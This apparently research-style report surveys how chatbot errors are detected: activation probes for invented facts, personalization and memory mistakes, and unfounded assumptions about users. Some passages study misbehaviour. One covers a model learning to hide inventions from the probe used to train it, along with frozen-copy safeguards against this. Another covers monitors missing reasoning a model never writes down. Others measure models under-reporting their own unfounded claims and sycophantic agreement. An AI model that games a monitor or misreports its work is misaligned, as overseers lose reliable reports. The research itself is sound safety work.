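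A plain probe of this kind leaves the model unchanged. Researchers can also retrain the model lightly along with the probe, so that its activations separate inventions from facts more clearly. Obeso and colleagues did this with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights in the layers before the probe.

Retraining can also change what the model writes. After retraining without any safeguard, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%, and GPT-4.1 preferred the retrained model's answers to the original's only 36% of the time. When Obeso and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities, the MMLU score rose to 71.2% and the preference rate to 53%, while the probe's AUC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

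Some retrained models also became more cautious. Asked about collagen for knee arthritis, the original Llama-3.1-8B listed several studies with journals, volumes and page numbers. A retrained version also cited studies, but when it reached its reference list, it wrote that it couldn't find them. Obeso and colleagues present such cases as anecdotes, and they saw the change only when they attached the probe to the model's last layer.

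### How well probes work

This table gives AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Obeso and colleagues trained the probes without medical answers from this test set or any maths problems, so those columns show how well the probes handle unfamiliar material.

| Method | Long answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
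| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Plain (linear) probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Retrained (LoRA) probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes have a large lead over the older methods on long answers, including medical ones like the reply to the nurse. The older methods do better on trivia, where token entropy (0.94) slightly beat the plain probe (0.92) for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The trivia scores are probably too high for every method, because the test left out questions that a model got right only some of the time.

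Training probes on trivia avoided the expense of labeling long answers, but those probes didn't work well on long answers. They scored about 0.10 AUC lower there than probes trained on long answers, however many trivia examples they were given. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 AUC when tested on trivia.

An AUC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of sound details, the retrained probe caught 72% of the invented details in Llama-3.3-70B's long answers and 68% in Llama-3.1-8B's. For the larger model, the plain probe caught 65% and semantic entropy caught 39%. In a draft with 40 sound details and 10 invented ones, the retrained probe would catch about seven of the invented details, miss three, and wrongly flag four sound ones.

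### Checking another model's text

A probe reads a model's activations, so a company that rents a model from another developer usually can't attach one. It could instead run the finished draft through an open model and probe that model's activations. Obeso and colleagues tried this with every pairing of their five models. The AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC for a probe reading text written by its own model.

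This result suggests that the probes pick up something that another model can also register while reading the text, perhaps that a detail doesn't fit with anything it learned. They don't seem to depend mainly on signs of doubt found only in the model that wrote the text. Consistent with this, probes on larger models did better, and text from larger models was harder to check. A large model may state true facts that a small one never learned, and the small model's probe may then wrongly flag them as invented. A company that used a small open model to check a frontier model would probably have this problem often.

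*Grounding Probes* (2026) develops the idea for answers that models write from supplied documents. Its probe is attached to a separate "observer" model and reached an AUC of 0.894 on RAGTruth, a standard collection of such answers. Pooling different tasks raised this score, because inventions are more common in some tasks than in others. The average AUC within tasks was 0.859.

The probe did much worse where inventions were rare. Two of the six writing models produced faulty answers only about 10% of the time. On these, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to about 0.40, compared with 0.76 overall. All six models date from 2023. The newest models produce faulty answers at broadly similar rates to those two when they summarize documents, so 0.40 may be the better guide to current use. Each new observer model also needs its own probe, and nobody has tested whether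 a probe built for one observer works on another.

### False links between real things

Probes of this kind look for invented names, dates and figures, but many errors falsely link real things. Obeso and colleagues give the example "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy and the year are both real, so if the phrase is wrong, the mistake is in connecting them to a particular person. The AI-drafted message about the lawyer and the appeal contained the same type of error.

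The probe got some training on such cases. Claude was told to mark a real name as wrong if it didn't fit the sentence, so a real scientist credited with someone else's discovery should count as an error. When no single word was at fault, Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase. But half of the labelled stretches were no more than five tokens long, and nine in ten no more than 13, so the probe trained on few such examples.

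Scoring by the highest token probably makes the problem worse. A wrong year, as in "born in 2002", gives the check one wrong token to find, but in a false claim that a real researcher ran a real trial, each name may look familiar and score low. An entailment judge that has the trial report is better able to catch this error.

Obeso and colleagues also didn't design their probes to find faulty reasoning or answers that contradict a supplied document. The maths results suggest that the probes pick up some broader sign that an answer is wrong, but it isn't clear how far this extends.

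### What happens when the probe can stop an answer

Obeso and colleagues also tested a complete check on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The probe scored each token as the model wrote it, and if any score was above 0.5, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with "I don't know".

With the check, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 19.1% of questions, down from 76.1%, and the accuracy of its attempts rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, but correct answers fell from about 21 to 10. Across the five models, the check removed 46% to 71% of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues conclude that this trade-off makes the method impractical where users expect answers to be both accurate and helpful.

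The two-attempt check on Gemini 3 Pro looks much better. It removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers and only one in seven of the correct ones. The difference probably has more to do with the models than with the methods. Gemini answered most of its questions correctly before the check, while Llama got only 21% right, so Llama had far more bad guesses to remove. The Llama results are therefore a poor guide to how many correct answers a check would remove on a current frontier model. Repeated sampling remains a reasonable choice for short answers, where a second attempt takes little compute.

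In a long answer, the checker could remove only the detail that failed the check. This should do less harm, because one false alarm would no longer remove the whole answer.

### Using a probe to train the model

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that the activation pattern a probe uses to detect inventions is not useful for correcting them, for instance by pushing the model's activations away from that pattern. A hidden check would therefore need some other way to repair what the probe finds. The paper points out that researchers often assume the same pattern will work for correction, but usually test detection and correction separately, and often on different models. The paper tests both in the same models, at several sizes.

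Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire AI used probes as a reward in training. One probe finds checkable details in an answer from Gemma 3 12B, and another estimates whether each detail is invented. When the second probe flags a detail, the model opens a separate working space to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections respectively, and training favours the responses that score well.

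The probes are much cheaper to use than a model with web search. Scoring the first 300 training steps with them cost about $3,800 in computing, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost about $344,000. Using the probes to choose the best of 256 possible repairs for each invention also gave a success rate almost 15 percentage points higher than using Gemma's own written ratings.

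The full system reduced inventions by 58%, mostly by running the check while the model was writing. The trained model alone invented only 10% less than the original. Another 35 percentage points came from putting repairs into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The repairs themselves contributed the last 13 points. These figures depend on generating 32 versions of each repair and using the probes to choose the best.

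After training, the model's average answer still contained about 63 checkable details, so it had not simply learned to say less. Its scores on standard tests hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU.

With repairs in place, 85% of the check's flags were right, but it caught only 56% of inventions. Of those it caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. The system therefore corrected or properly retracted only about a third of all inventions. Gemini 2.5 Pro both supplied the training labels and graded the final results, so any mistakes it makes consistently would not show up in these numbers, though Prasad and colleagues audited some of the labels by hand.

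Another danger of training a model against a probe is that the model might earn a higher reward by changing its activations so that the probe no longer recognises inventions, rather than by making fewer things up. The probe would then flag fewer problems while users saw just as many. Prasad and colleagues guard against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training can affect that copy only through the words it writes, so changes to its own activations can't hide an invention. It could still learn phrasings that the probe misses. The researchers found no sign of this, but accept that it might happen with longer training.

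They also never trained the model directly against the two probes for detecting inventions. That seems a sensible rule for any hidden check, because once a model has been trained against a probe, the probe's result is weaker evidence that an answer is sound.

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses a similar safeguard in a system that searches for evidence before it answers. One part plans the searches, another selects the evidence and a third writes the answer. All three receive the same reward, which combines a score for how closely the answer matches a known correct one with a penalty for signs of hallucination. A frozen critic calculates the penalty from the activity of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Because the reward also depends on matching the correct answer, the system would earn little from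 a wrong answer that avoided the penalty. This protection only works for questions whose answers the developers already know.

### How far to rely on internal monitors

Anthropic now treats reading models' internal activity as urgent. Its researcher Jack Lindsey explains why in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), arguing that as models improve, more of their thinking is absent from their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. A monitor that reads only text may therefore miss more over time.

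新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, reports that Anthropic doesn't yet consider such monitors reliable enough to be the main safeguard, but finds that they can catch problems other monitoring misses. The post is mainly about misbehaviour such as cyberattacks and attempts to hide forbidden actions, so it doesn't directly assess fabrication probes. But Obeso and colleagues also judged their own probes not yet reliable enough for real products.

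Anthropic is also developing tools that can report things no one trained a probe to find. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. A closer match to the original means the description carried more information. Some descriptions mention the user's apparent gender or occupation, which could help a checker trace a guess that the user is a mother.

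For invented facts, a probe may be most useful for deciding where to search. Prasad and colleagues suggest calling a checker that needs more computation when the probe's confidence is low. In the night-shift draft, the system could search for the Oslo trial if the probe scored it as doubtful, and skip details with very low scores for invention. This would avoid most of the searches needed to check every claim, but an invented detail with a very low score would reach the user unchecked.

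## What chatbots wrongly assume about their users

Only what the user has said or shared, not a medical database, could show whether the nurse in the night-shift example is a mother. Chatbots now have far more of this material to use. Google's Personal Intelligence, launched in January 2026, lets the Gemini assistant use people's emails, photos, searches and YouTube activity if they turn it on. According to Google's help page *About personalization with Connected Apps*, users can now also connect contacts, calendars and payment data, and Gemini uses all this for "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world".

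### Faults Google found in its own assistant

More data gives a chatbot more chances to misread it. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) listed the feature's known faults at launch, with examples but no error rates.

| Fault | Google's example | What the data supports |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a relative's tastes for the user's | Gemini suggests heavy metal concerts because the user bought tickets for a brother | The user bought the tickets |
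| Missing a returned purchase | It recommends the next book in a series after the user returned the first | The user once bought the first book |
| Missing a life change | It suggests an anniversary dinner with a former partner | The two were once a couple |
| Applying one interest to everything | It plans a trip to Australia around coffee shops | The user likes coffee shops |
| Forgetting a correction | It suggests a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak | The user doesn't usually eat steak |
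| Confusing family roles | It takes a mother for a grandmother | The emails are ambiguous |
| Mixing up dates | It treats a future application deadline as past | The deadline is still to come |

Nothing in the nurse's message suggested children, but most of these errors start from something real. The receipt for the concert tickets is real, but it shows only that the user paid for them. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) gives a similar example, in which hundreds of photos at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that the user loves golf, when he goes there because he loves his son. A record of stated facts could catch such errors only if it noted who each fact was about, when it was true and whether anything later cancelled it.

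In the Australian trip example, the chatbot makes a different mistake by using a true fact that has little to do with the request. The user does like coffee shops, so a checker that only compares claims with the record would find nothing wrong.

Google relies partly on users to correct Gemini's wrong assumptions about them. They can tell Gemini "I don't like golf", and since November 2026 they can also see and edit what it remembers about them, as Campbell (2026) reports in *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. But corrections sometimes fail, as the steakhouse example shows, and users can correct only the assumptions they notice. Google also wants Gemini to avoid unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, but that rule would not cover assumptions about golf or heavy metal.

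### How often models go beyond the evidence

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues measured the problem with a test called MirageBench and found that all twelve models over-infer. They created 150 fictional users, each with a profile of 15 attributes, and showed the models only three facts about each one. One user, Alex, works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over his coffee.

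Each model then carried out six tasks for each user. It wrote a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, planned a weekend in an unfamiliar city, chose a $100 birthday gift, described the user's home, and named the user's biggest source of stress. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked out all 143,616 claims about the users and assigned one of four labels to each claim.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Average share |
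|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | A user who described a climbing trip enjoys climbing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | A user watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | Applies a group pattern to one person | A software engineer has a modern, functional home | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | A climber with a cat wants a partner who shares their passion for adventure | 31.1% |

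The last two labels together count as over-inference. On average, they covered 41.6% of claims, from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. "As a mother" would probably count as a stereotype. But models invented details about three times as often as they stereotyped, so a checker that looked only for stereotypes would miss most over-inferences.

The judge's labels seem fairly reliable. One person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers, and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was an over-inference. However, Sun and colleagues have not yet repeated the test with a second judge. The judge also comes from the same developer as Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate, and any leniency towards a related model would have lowered that rate.

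The 150 users included 50 who fit common stereotypes, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, and 50 who defy them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who lifts weights competitively. Models over-inferred in 44.8% of claims about the first group and 37.0% of claims about the second, and all twelve models showed this gap. The models never saw the full profiles, so the difference must come from the three facts they did see. If a teacher mentions a 500-pound deadlift, for example, a model may be less likely to assume he is a typical teacher. The rate for the 50 users with no strong stereotype either way was 43.9%, so ordinary users who reveal nothing surprising may get about as many unfounded claims as people who match a stereotype.

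### Tasks that demand invention

The rate depended heavily on what the user asked for.

| Task | Stereotype | Fabricated | Total over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
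| Choose a birthday gift | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

A model can base a gift for Alex on his climbing, but he didn't describe his home. A letter of recommendation needs achievements, so models invented some, such as having "mentored junior colleagues". These tasks almost require invention, so they raise the overall rate of it. The instruction to be "specific and personalized", which every model received, probably raised the rate further.

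The scoring is also strict, counting a claim as an over-inference even if the request implies it. A user who asks for a weekend itinerary is presumably planning a trip, but a sentence that mentions the planned trip fails because the trip isn't among the three facts. Sun and colleagues accept that this makes the rates for such tasks upper bounds.

Unfounded claims also differ in how much harm they do. Someone who asks a chatbot to guess what their home looks like knows the answer is a guess, and a hidden check that removed every guess would leave no answer. An invented achievement in a letter to an employer does much more harm, because the employer will take it as fact. The 27% rate for gifts may be a better estimate for ordinary advice, though even there the model had instructions to personalize its answer.

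### What models report about their own assumptions

Sun and colleagues also tested whether models could check their own claims about the user. After each task, they gave the model its answer back and asked it to apply the same four labels. The last column below shows how well each model separated its better answers from its worse ones. It gives the chance that the model reported a higher rate of over-inference for an answer with above-median over-inference than for one with below-median over-inference, using that model's own median.

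| Model | Over-inference found by the judge | Over-inference the model reported | AUC within the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 13.0% | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 45.4% | 40.8% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1% | 20.1% | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 44.6% | 33.0% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 44.5% | 45.4% | 0.83 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 43.1% | 58.2% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% | 0.76 |
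| GLM-5.1 | 40.2% | 49.6% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 46.4% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.6% | 49.0% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 41.6% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.1% | 43.2% | 0.74 |

A company that chose the model with the lowest self-reported rate would pick Qwen3-8B, which the judge ranked worst. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the self-reported rates and the judge's rates was −0.60, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders and 0 no relationship. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so the true relationship could be close to zero. Either way, self-reported rates are a poor basis for choosing between models. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models apply the labels more strictly than others, in which case the self-reported rates would reflect strictness as much as behaviour.

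Within a single model, the self-audit was more useful. Eight of the twelve models reached an AUC of at least 0.75. The AUC compares whole answers, because the model and the judge split each answer into claims separately and nobody could match the claims one to one. It may also overstate how well the models detect inventions, since a model that gave home descriptions a higher rate than gift suggestions would score fairly well without recognising any particular invention. A company could still use a self-audit to decide which answers need a closer look, with a threshold set for its own model.

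Models were far more careful when Sun and colleagues asked them to list everything they could reasonably infer from the three facts and to explain each inference. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the items incorrect. Models mostly invented details when they had to write a profile or a letter. This is a reason to check claims about the user in a separate step, when the model doesn't also have to write a complete text. Checking matters more when the chatbot has a memory, because a stored invention can reappear in later conversations.

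### How often ordinary prompts invite an assumption

Most people don't ask a chatbot to describe their home. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from more typical requests, although they were testing whether automated methods could spot differences between two models by comparing their answers. One pair consisted of Google's Gemma 2 9B and a version trained in an earlier study to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The methods failed to find this difference in answers to 1,000 prompts from real conversations, so the researchers investigated why.

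Only 57 of the prompts left the user's gender unclear and had answers that could noticeably change if the user were a woman. Kempf and colleagues generated 200 answers to each with both models. Even the model trained to assume a female user did so in fewer than 7% of its answers. A larger test with 513 such prompts, drawn from nearly 20,000, gave similar results.

If the other 943 prompts never produced this assumption, it would appear in fewer than 4 of every 1,000 answers. MirageBench's figure of 41.6% is much higher, but it is the share of all claims about a user that are unfounded, while Kempf and colleagues count answers that make one particular assumption. Their test also leaves out assumptions that the user is a man, has children or lives in the United States, and it used a small model with no memory of the user. Still, the result suggests that many everyday answers say little about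 the user, so a checker would often have no claims about the user to check.

The assumptions that did appear could be easy to miss. One prompt asked for a guidebook article on staying safe in Morocco, and about 30% of the retrained model's answers assumed the reader was a woman. One began some advice with "As a woman". The judges had trouble with subtler cases. When two answers to a similar prompt advised modest dress, "especially for women", the same judge decided that only one assumed a female user. General advice that mentions women isn't an assumption about the user, so a checker needs a clear rule for such sentences.

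### Explaining a person's distress by their identity

A chatbot can also make unfounded assumptions about someone who has stated their identity. In November 2026, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *CompAIssionate Other* using social media posts by people in distress. They used 654 posts that expressed suicidal thoughts, 153 about loneliness or lack of love with no suicidal content, and 500 about self-harm from a second collection. None of the posts mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality, gender identity, disability or immigration status.

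Goel and colleagues added one sentence to the start of each post, such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White", and left the rest unchanged. They used nine marginalized identities, four majority ones, and "student" and "teacher" as neutral comparisons. They also included a version with no added sentence. Six models answered every version. Another model, GPT-5-nano, then judged whether each reply suggested that the identity was a cause of the distress. One of the researchers checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 49.

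In one post, a person recovering from surgery was worried about rent and their relationship. When the post included "I'm White", the model's reply mentioned "financial worries". When it included "I'm an immigrant", the same model instead mentioned "your immigration status", although the writer had not said their status was causing trouble.

Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.5-9B blamed a marginalized identity most often, in 4.6% and 4.8% of replies to the suicidal posts respectively, compared with 0.5% for majority identities. The rate for marginalized identities was 1.2% for MedGemma, a medical model, and 0.4% or less for GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini. Rates varied widely by identity.

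| Identity | Gemini 3.8 Flash, suicidal posts | Qwen3.5-9B, suicidal posts | All six models, suicidal posts | All six models, other distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 14.4% | 10.7% | 5.1% | 14.3% |
| Trans | 6.9% | 9.9% | 3.5% | 8.6% |
| Black | 5.2% | 6.0% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| Gay | 4.3% | 4.0% | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Latino | 3.1% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| Disabled | 2.5% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
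| Lesbian | 2.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Bisexual | 1.8% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Muslim | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Majority identities (average) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

On the second collection, Gemini linked immigrants' distress to their status in 34% of replies, and Qwen did so in 20%. The smallest differences deserve less weight because the judge recorded a link in 1.7% of Gemini's replies to suicidal posts with no added sentence, even though those posts disclosed no identity.

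Standard safety measures would not have detected the pattern. Each model refused, recognised the risk of suicide and offered crisis contacts at almost the same rates for marginalized and majority identities. The models rarely offered tailored help to immigrants, the group whose identity they blamed most. In the two collections about suicide and self-harm, 15% to 28% of replies to LGBTQ+ writers included a service for LGBTQ+ people, such as the Trevor Project, compared with less than 3% of replies to immigrants that included a service for immigrants.

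Some of these explanations may be true. Discrimination does harm mental health, and a writer might feel understood if a reply mentioned it. But a pattern across a population can't show why one person is distressed. The sentence is hard for a checker to catch because the record shows that the user is an immigrant and is in distress, and only the causal link is missing. A probe that looks for invented names and dates has the same difficulty with false links between real things.

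Goel and colleagues also tried longer instructions, written with a clinician, that had the model judge the level of risk first and then follow a set response for that level. With these instructions, the share of replies that blamed a marginalized identity fell from 1.9% to 0.3% on the suicidal posts and from 3.6% to 0.8% on the second collection. At least 93% of replies gave crisis contacts. But the replies also engaged less with the person's identity overall, including in ways that might have helped.

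The instructions never mention identity. For a person in crisis, they ask for a reply of under about 150 words and rule out general advice, so the improvement may come mostly from leaving the model little room to explain anything. Goel and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a more precise rule that would let a model acknowledge an identity and ask whether it matters, but not assert that it caused the distress. A hidden check could apply this rule by rewriting "the added stress of your immigration status" as a question.

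### When the user's history changes the facts

Stored information about a user can also distort answers to questions that have nothing to do with the user. Suppose someone has often discussed one novelist with a chatbot, then asks who wrote a book by another. The chatbot may name the first novelist. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) call this a personalization-induced hallucination, meaning that the model answers correctly without the user's history and incorrectly with it.

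Researchers built a test from long conversation histories and factual questions that require several steps of reasoning. For each user, they picked a question that resembled topics in the history but couldn't be answered from it. Three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters received the history in four forms, such as extracts from old chats or a summary of the user. The models answered between 8.8% and 40.4% of the factual questions correctly. In a further test with extracts from old chats, accuracy fell as the researchers supplied more history.

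These figures are a poor guide to how often the problem occurs in normal use, because the researchers chose questions likely to cause confusion. Their prompts also told the models to answer from the chat history or its summary, even when the question was about the world. A model that followed this instruction closely would often fail.

An experiment on learning has the same problem. Small language models played students, and larger ones taught them facts they didn't know. Students whose teacher had a user's history gave correct answers 10.5% less often on average. But those teachers had instructions to answer concisely based on the history, while the others had instructions to explain the topic step by step to a beginner. Some of the gap may come from worse teaching due to the different instructions, and nobody ran the experiment with human learners.

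The proposed remedy is more convincing as a demonstration of the cause. It compares the model's activations at one late layer with and without the history:

v = h(with history) − h(without history)

A probe estimates whether the user's history is likely to spoil a factual answer. If its score is above a threshold, the system subtracts the change that the history made to a layer's activations, which returns that layer to the state it would have had without the history. In one set-up with Llama-3.1-8B, a version of this method raised accuracy on factual questions from 17.2% to 75.2%, while accuracy on questions about the user barely changed, from 47.2% to 46.4%. A version that only nudged the activations raised factual accuracy to 20.8%.

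A company that rents its model can't edit activations, but its checker could apply the same idea by generating a second answer without the user's history. If the two answers disagree about a fact that doesn't concern the user, the history is a likely cause. To limit the extra computation, the system could run this check only on factual questions that resemble the user's past conversations.

### Memories used where they don't belong

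The coffee-shop trip to Australia is an example of a true memory used in the wrong place. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for this fault and two related ones with 1,700 items based on 20 people's long conversations.

The first fault is irrelevance. If a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, the answer should leave cooking out. Some questions are designed to sound related to the user's interests when they aren't. The second is sycophancy, which includes agreeing with a user's factual mistake, taking their side in a moral dispute, or confirming a memory the system doesn't have. The third is repetition, where the model gives nearly the same answer to different questions because it keeps returning to the same memory.

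Hu and colleagues tested six models with and without memory. Adding memory lowered their scores by 26.2% to 61.1%, and the more elaborate memory systems generally did worse than simple retrieval of old messages. On plainly irrelevant questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with simple retrieval, and 38.0 with a system called MemU. Its score for resisting users' factual mistakes fell from 81.0 to 38.6 with simple retrieval. The models are no longer current, and the questions are synthetic, so the drop may be a different size in the newest chatbots.

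Two causes seem to work together. The memory systems nearly always returned memories, even when none were relevant to the question. The models then gave those memories more than twice as much attention per token as they gave the question. A filter that removed memories unlike the question would help with the cooking example, but not with the trap questions, where the misleading memories closely resembled the question.

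Hu and colleagues tried five ways of fixing this problem after the memories are retrieved and before the model writes its answer, such as reminding the model to judge whether each memory is relevant, or condensing the memories. The more effective methods raised GPT-4o-mini's scores by up to 20%, but often made it worse at recalling what the user had said, by up to 8.5%. The gentler methods preserved recall but raised scores by at most 6.7%. No method brought scores close to those without memory.

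Checking the finished draft would avoid part of this trade-off, because the model could keep its memories while the checker removed only the references that didn't help. But the checker would have to judge whether the record supports each personal detail and whether the answer needs it. It would have no source to consult for the second judgment. For example, a user planning a trip to Melbourne might welcome the mention of coffee shops.

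## Detecting an unfounded assumption about the user

A checker usually can't find out whether a claim about the user is true, because no public source covers most of a user's private life. It can only test whether anything the user has said or shared supports the claim.

Suppose 1,000 nurses send a chatbot the same message about sleeping after night shifts, and 500 of them are mothers. If the chatbot opens every reply with "As a mother", it will be right 500 times. But because the messages are identical, the checker can't tell the right guesses from the wrong ones and has to pass or fail all the replies. If the rule is that the user's message must support the assumption, every reply fails. The mothers lose an opening phrase they might have liked, but the other 500 nurses don't have to read a false claim about their families.

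If 95% of the nurses were mothers, the phrase would be wrong less often, but it would still be based on a fact about nurses rather than on anything this nurse said. The chatbot can cover the likely case by writing "if you have children".

### Checking the draft against the record

The checker first lists every claim the draft makes about the user. Turning a sentence into a question helps find the claims it assumes, because the question still implies them. For example, "As a mother working nights, do you need a dark bedroom?" no longer recommends a dark bedroom, but it still implies that the user is a mother.

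Advice can assume things about the user without stating them. Suppose the draft went on, "Ask your husband to do the school run so that you can sleep until two." This makes sense only if the user has a husband and a child at school. To find these assumptions, the checker can list what would have to be true of the user for each piece of advice to apply.

It then compares each claim with the record of stated facts and gives it one of three labels.

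| Claim about the user | Evidence in the record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Works nights | "I'm a nurse on night shifts" | Stated |
| Sleeps during the day after a shift | One step from working nights | Inferred with evidence |
| Is a mother | None | Unsupported |
| Has a husband | None | Unsupported |
| Has a child at school | None | Unsupported |

An entailment model can handle the "stated" label fairly easily. "Inferred with evidence" is harder because the evidence doesn't strictly entail the inference. A night nurse probably sleeps during the day, for example, but could stay up all day and sleep in the evening. The checker needs a rule for how far an inference may go, such as the single common-sense step that MirageBench allows. Longer chains quickly become unreliable. A model might reason that a nurse is probably a woman, that she is probably over 30, and that she therefore probably has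 children. If each step were 80% likely given the previous steps, the whole chain would hold only about 51% of the time.

The chatbot's own earlier replies shouldn't count as evidence about the user. If one reply says "As a mother" and the user doesn't object, a later draft may mention "your children", and a checker that counts the earlier reply as evidence will accept the phrase as supported. The user may just not have bothered to correct the assumption.

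### When the record is wrong

In a short chat, the record can be the user's exact messages. A chatbot that remembers years of conversations usually relies on a memory system, a program that extracts facts about the user, updates them when they change and retrieves them when they seem relevant. Each of these steps can introduce errors.

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on scripted conversations with 20 fictional users whose jobs, health, friendships and tastes changed over 10 to 20 years. The conversations averaged about 1,500 turns per user and contained almost 15,000 facts that the systems should have recorded. Human annotators reviewed more than half of the sessions and found about 96% of the material correct. After each session, GPT-4o compared what each system had stored with what it should have stored.

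As a further test, the researchers had the assistant mention a false detail about the user in some conversations, and the user didn't respond to it. A good memory system should ignore such details, because the user never confirmed them.

| Memory system | True facts recorded | Accuracy of stored memories | Planted details ignored | Updates made correctly | Updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
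| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 45% | 62% | 37% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43% | 62% | 56% | 25% | 75% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 57% | 26% | 74% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 52% | 16% | 82% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 81% | 5% | 94% |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | not measured | 47% | 52% |

One user had come to like parrots after years of disliking them, but the system stored the dislike. Another user's health had worsened to "poor", but the record still listed it as "good". The assistant called a third user's supportive friend Mark by mistake. The user corrected the name to Joseph, but the system still stored Mark.

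Recording more facts seems to make a system more likely to store planted details too. MemOS had the highest recall but stored more than half of the planted details. That share rose to 71% when Chen and colleagues padded the conversations with irrelevant material, to about a million tokens per user. Memobase left out most of the planted details but recorded few of the true facts.

If a fact is missing from the record, the checker flags a true statement, and the user gets a slightly less personal answer. If the record contains a false or outdated fact, the checker passes an unfounded claim in this conversation and every later one. One safeguard is to store the user's exact words and the date with each entry, and to have the checker read those words instead of the summary. If it read the user's own words about parrots, the checker would probably detect that the summary had reversed their meaning.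 An entry that no user message supports, such as the one about a friend called Mark, would have no quotation to store.

The conversations were synthetic, and real users may state facts less clearly or correct mistakes more often. Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company that develops MemOS, which is a reason for some caution about MemOS's lead over the other systems. The same connection makes the weaknesses they found in MemOS more believable.

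### Asking the model what it assumes

An answer can depend on an assumption about the user that it never states. When the nurse asks how to sleep better, a model might assume the nurse wants comfort and reply with sympathy about how hard night work is, leaving out most of the practical advice. The checker would find no false claim about the user to extract.

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) tried the simplest remedy. They showed the model a user's message and asked it to infer three possible "mental models" of the user, with a probability for each. For a question about the deadline for a master's degree in Hong Kong, a small Qwen model gave 0.6 to a student or someone helping one, 0.3 to an educational adviser, and 0.1 to a person with a general interest. In a more structured version, the model scored nine statements from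 0 to 1, including "the user is seeking validation" and "the user is right".

Cheng and colleagues then checked whether people agreed with the models' assumptions. For 90 messages, each model listed ten possible assumptions about the user, from most to least probable. Annotators saw the first, fifth and tenth, chose the best and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. The chosen assumptions averaged 4.3 for GPT-4o and 3.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B. Annotators chose each model's top-ranked assumption more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. The three models' structured scores matched the annotators' labels with an AUC of about 0.72.

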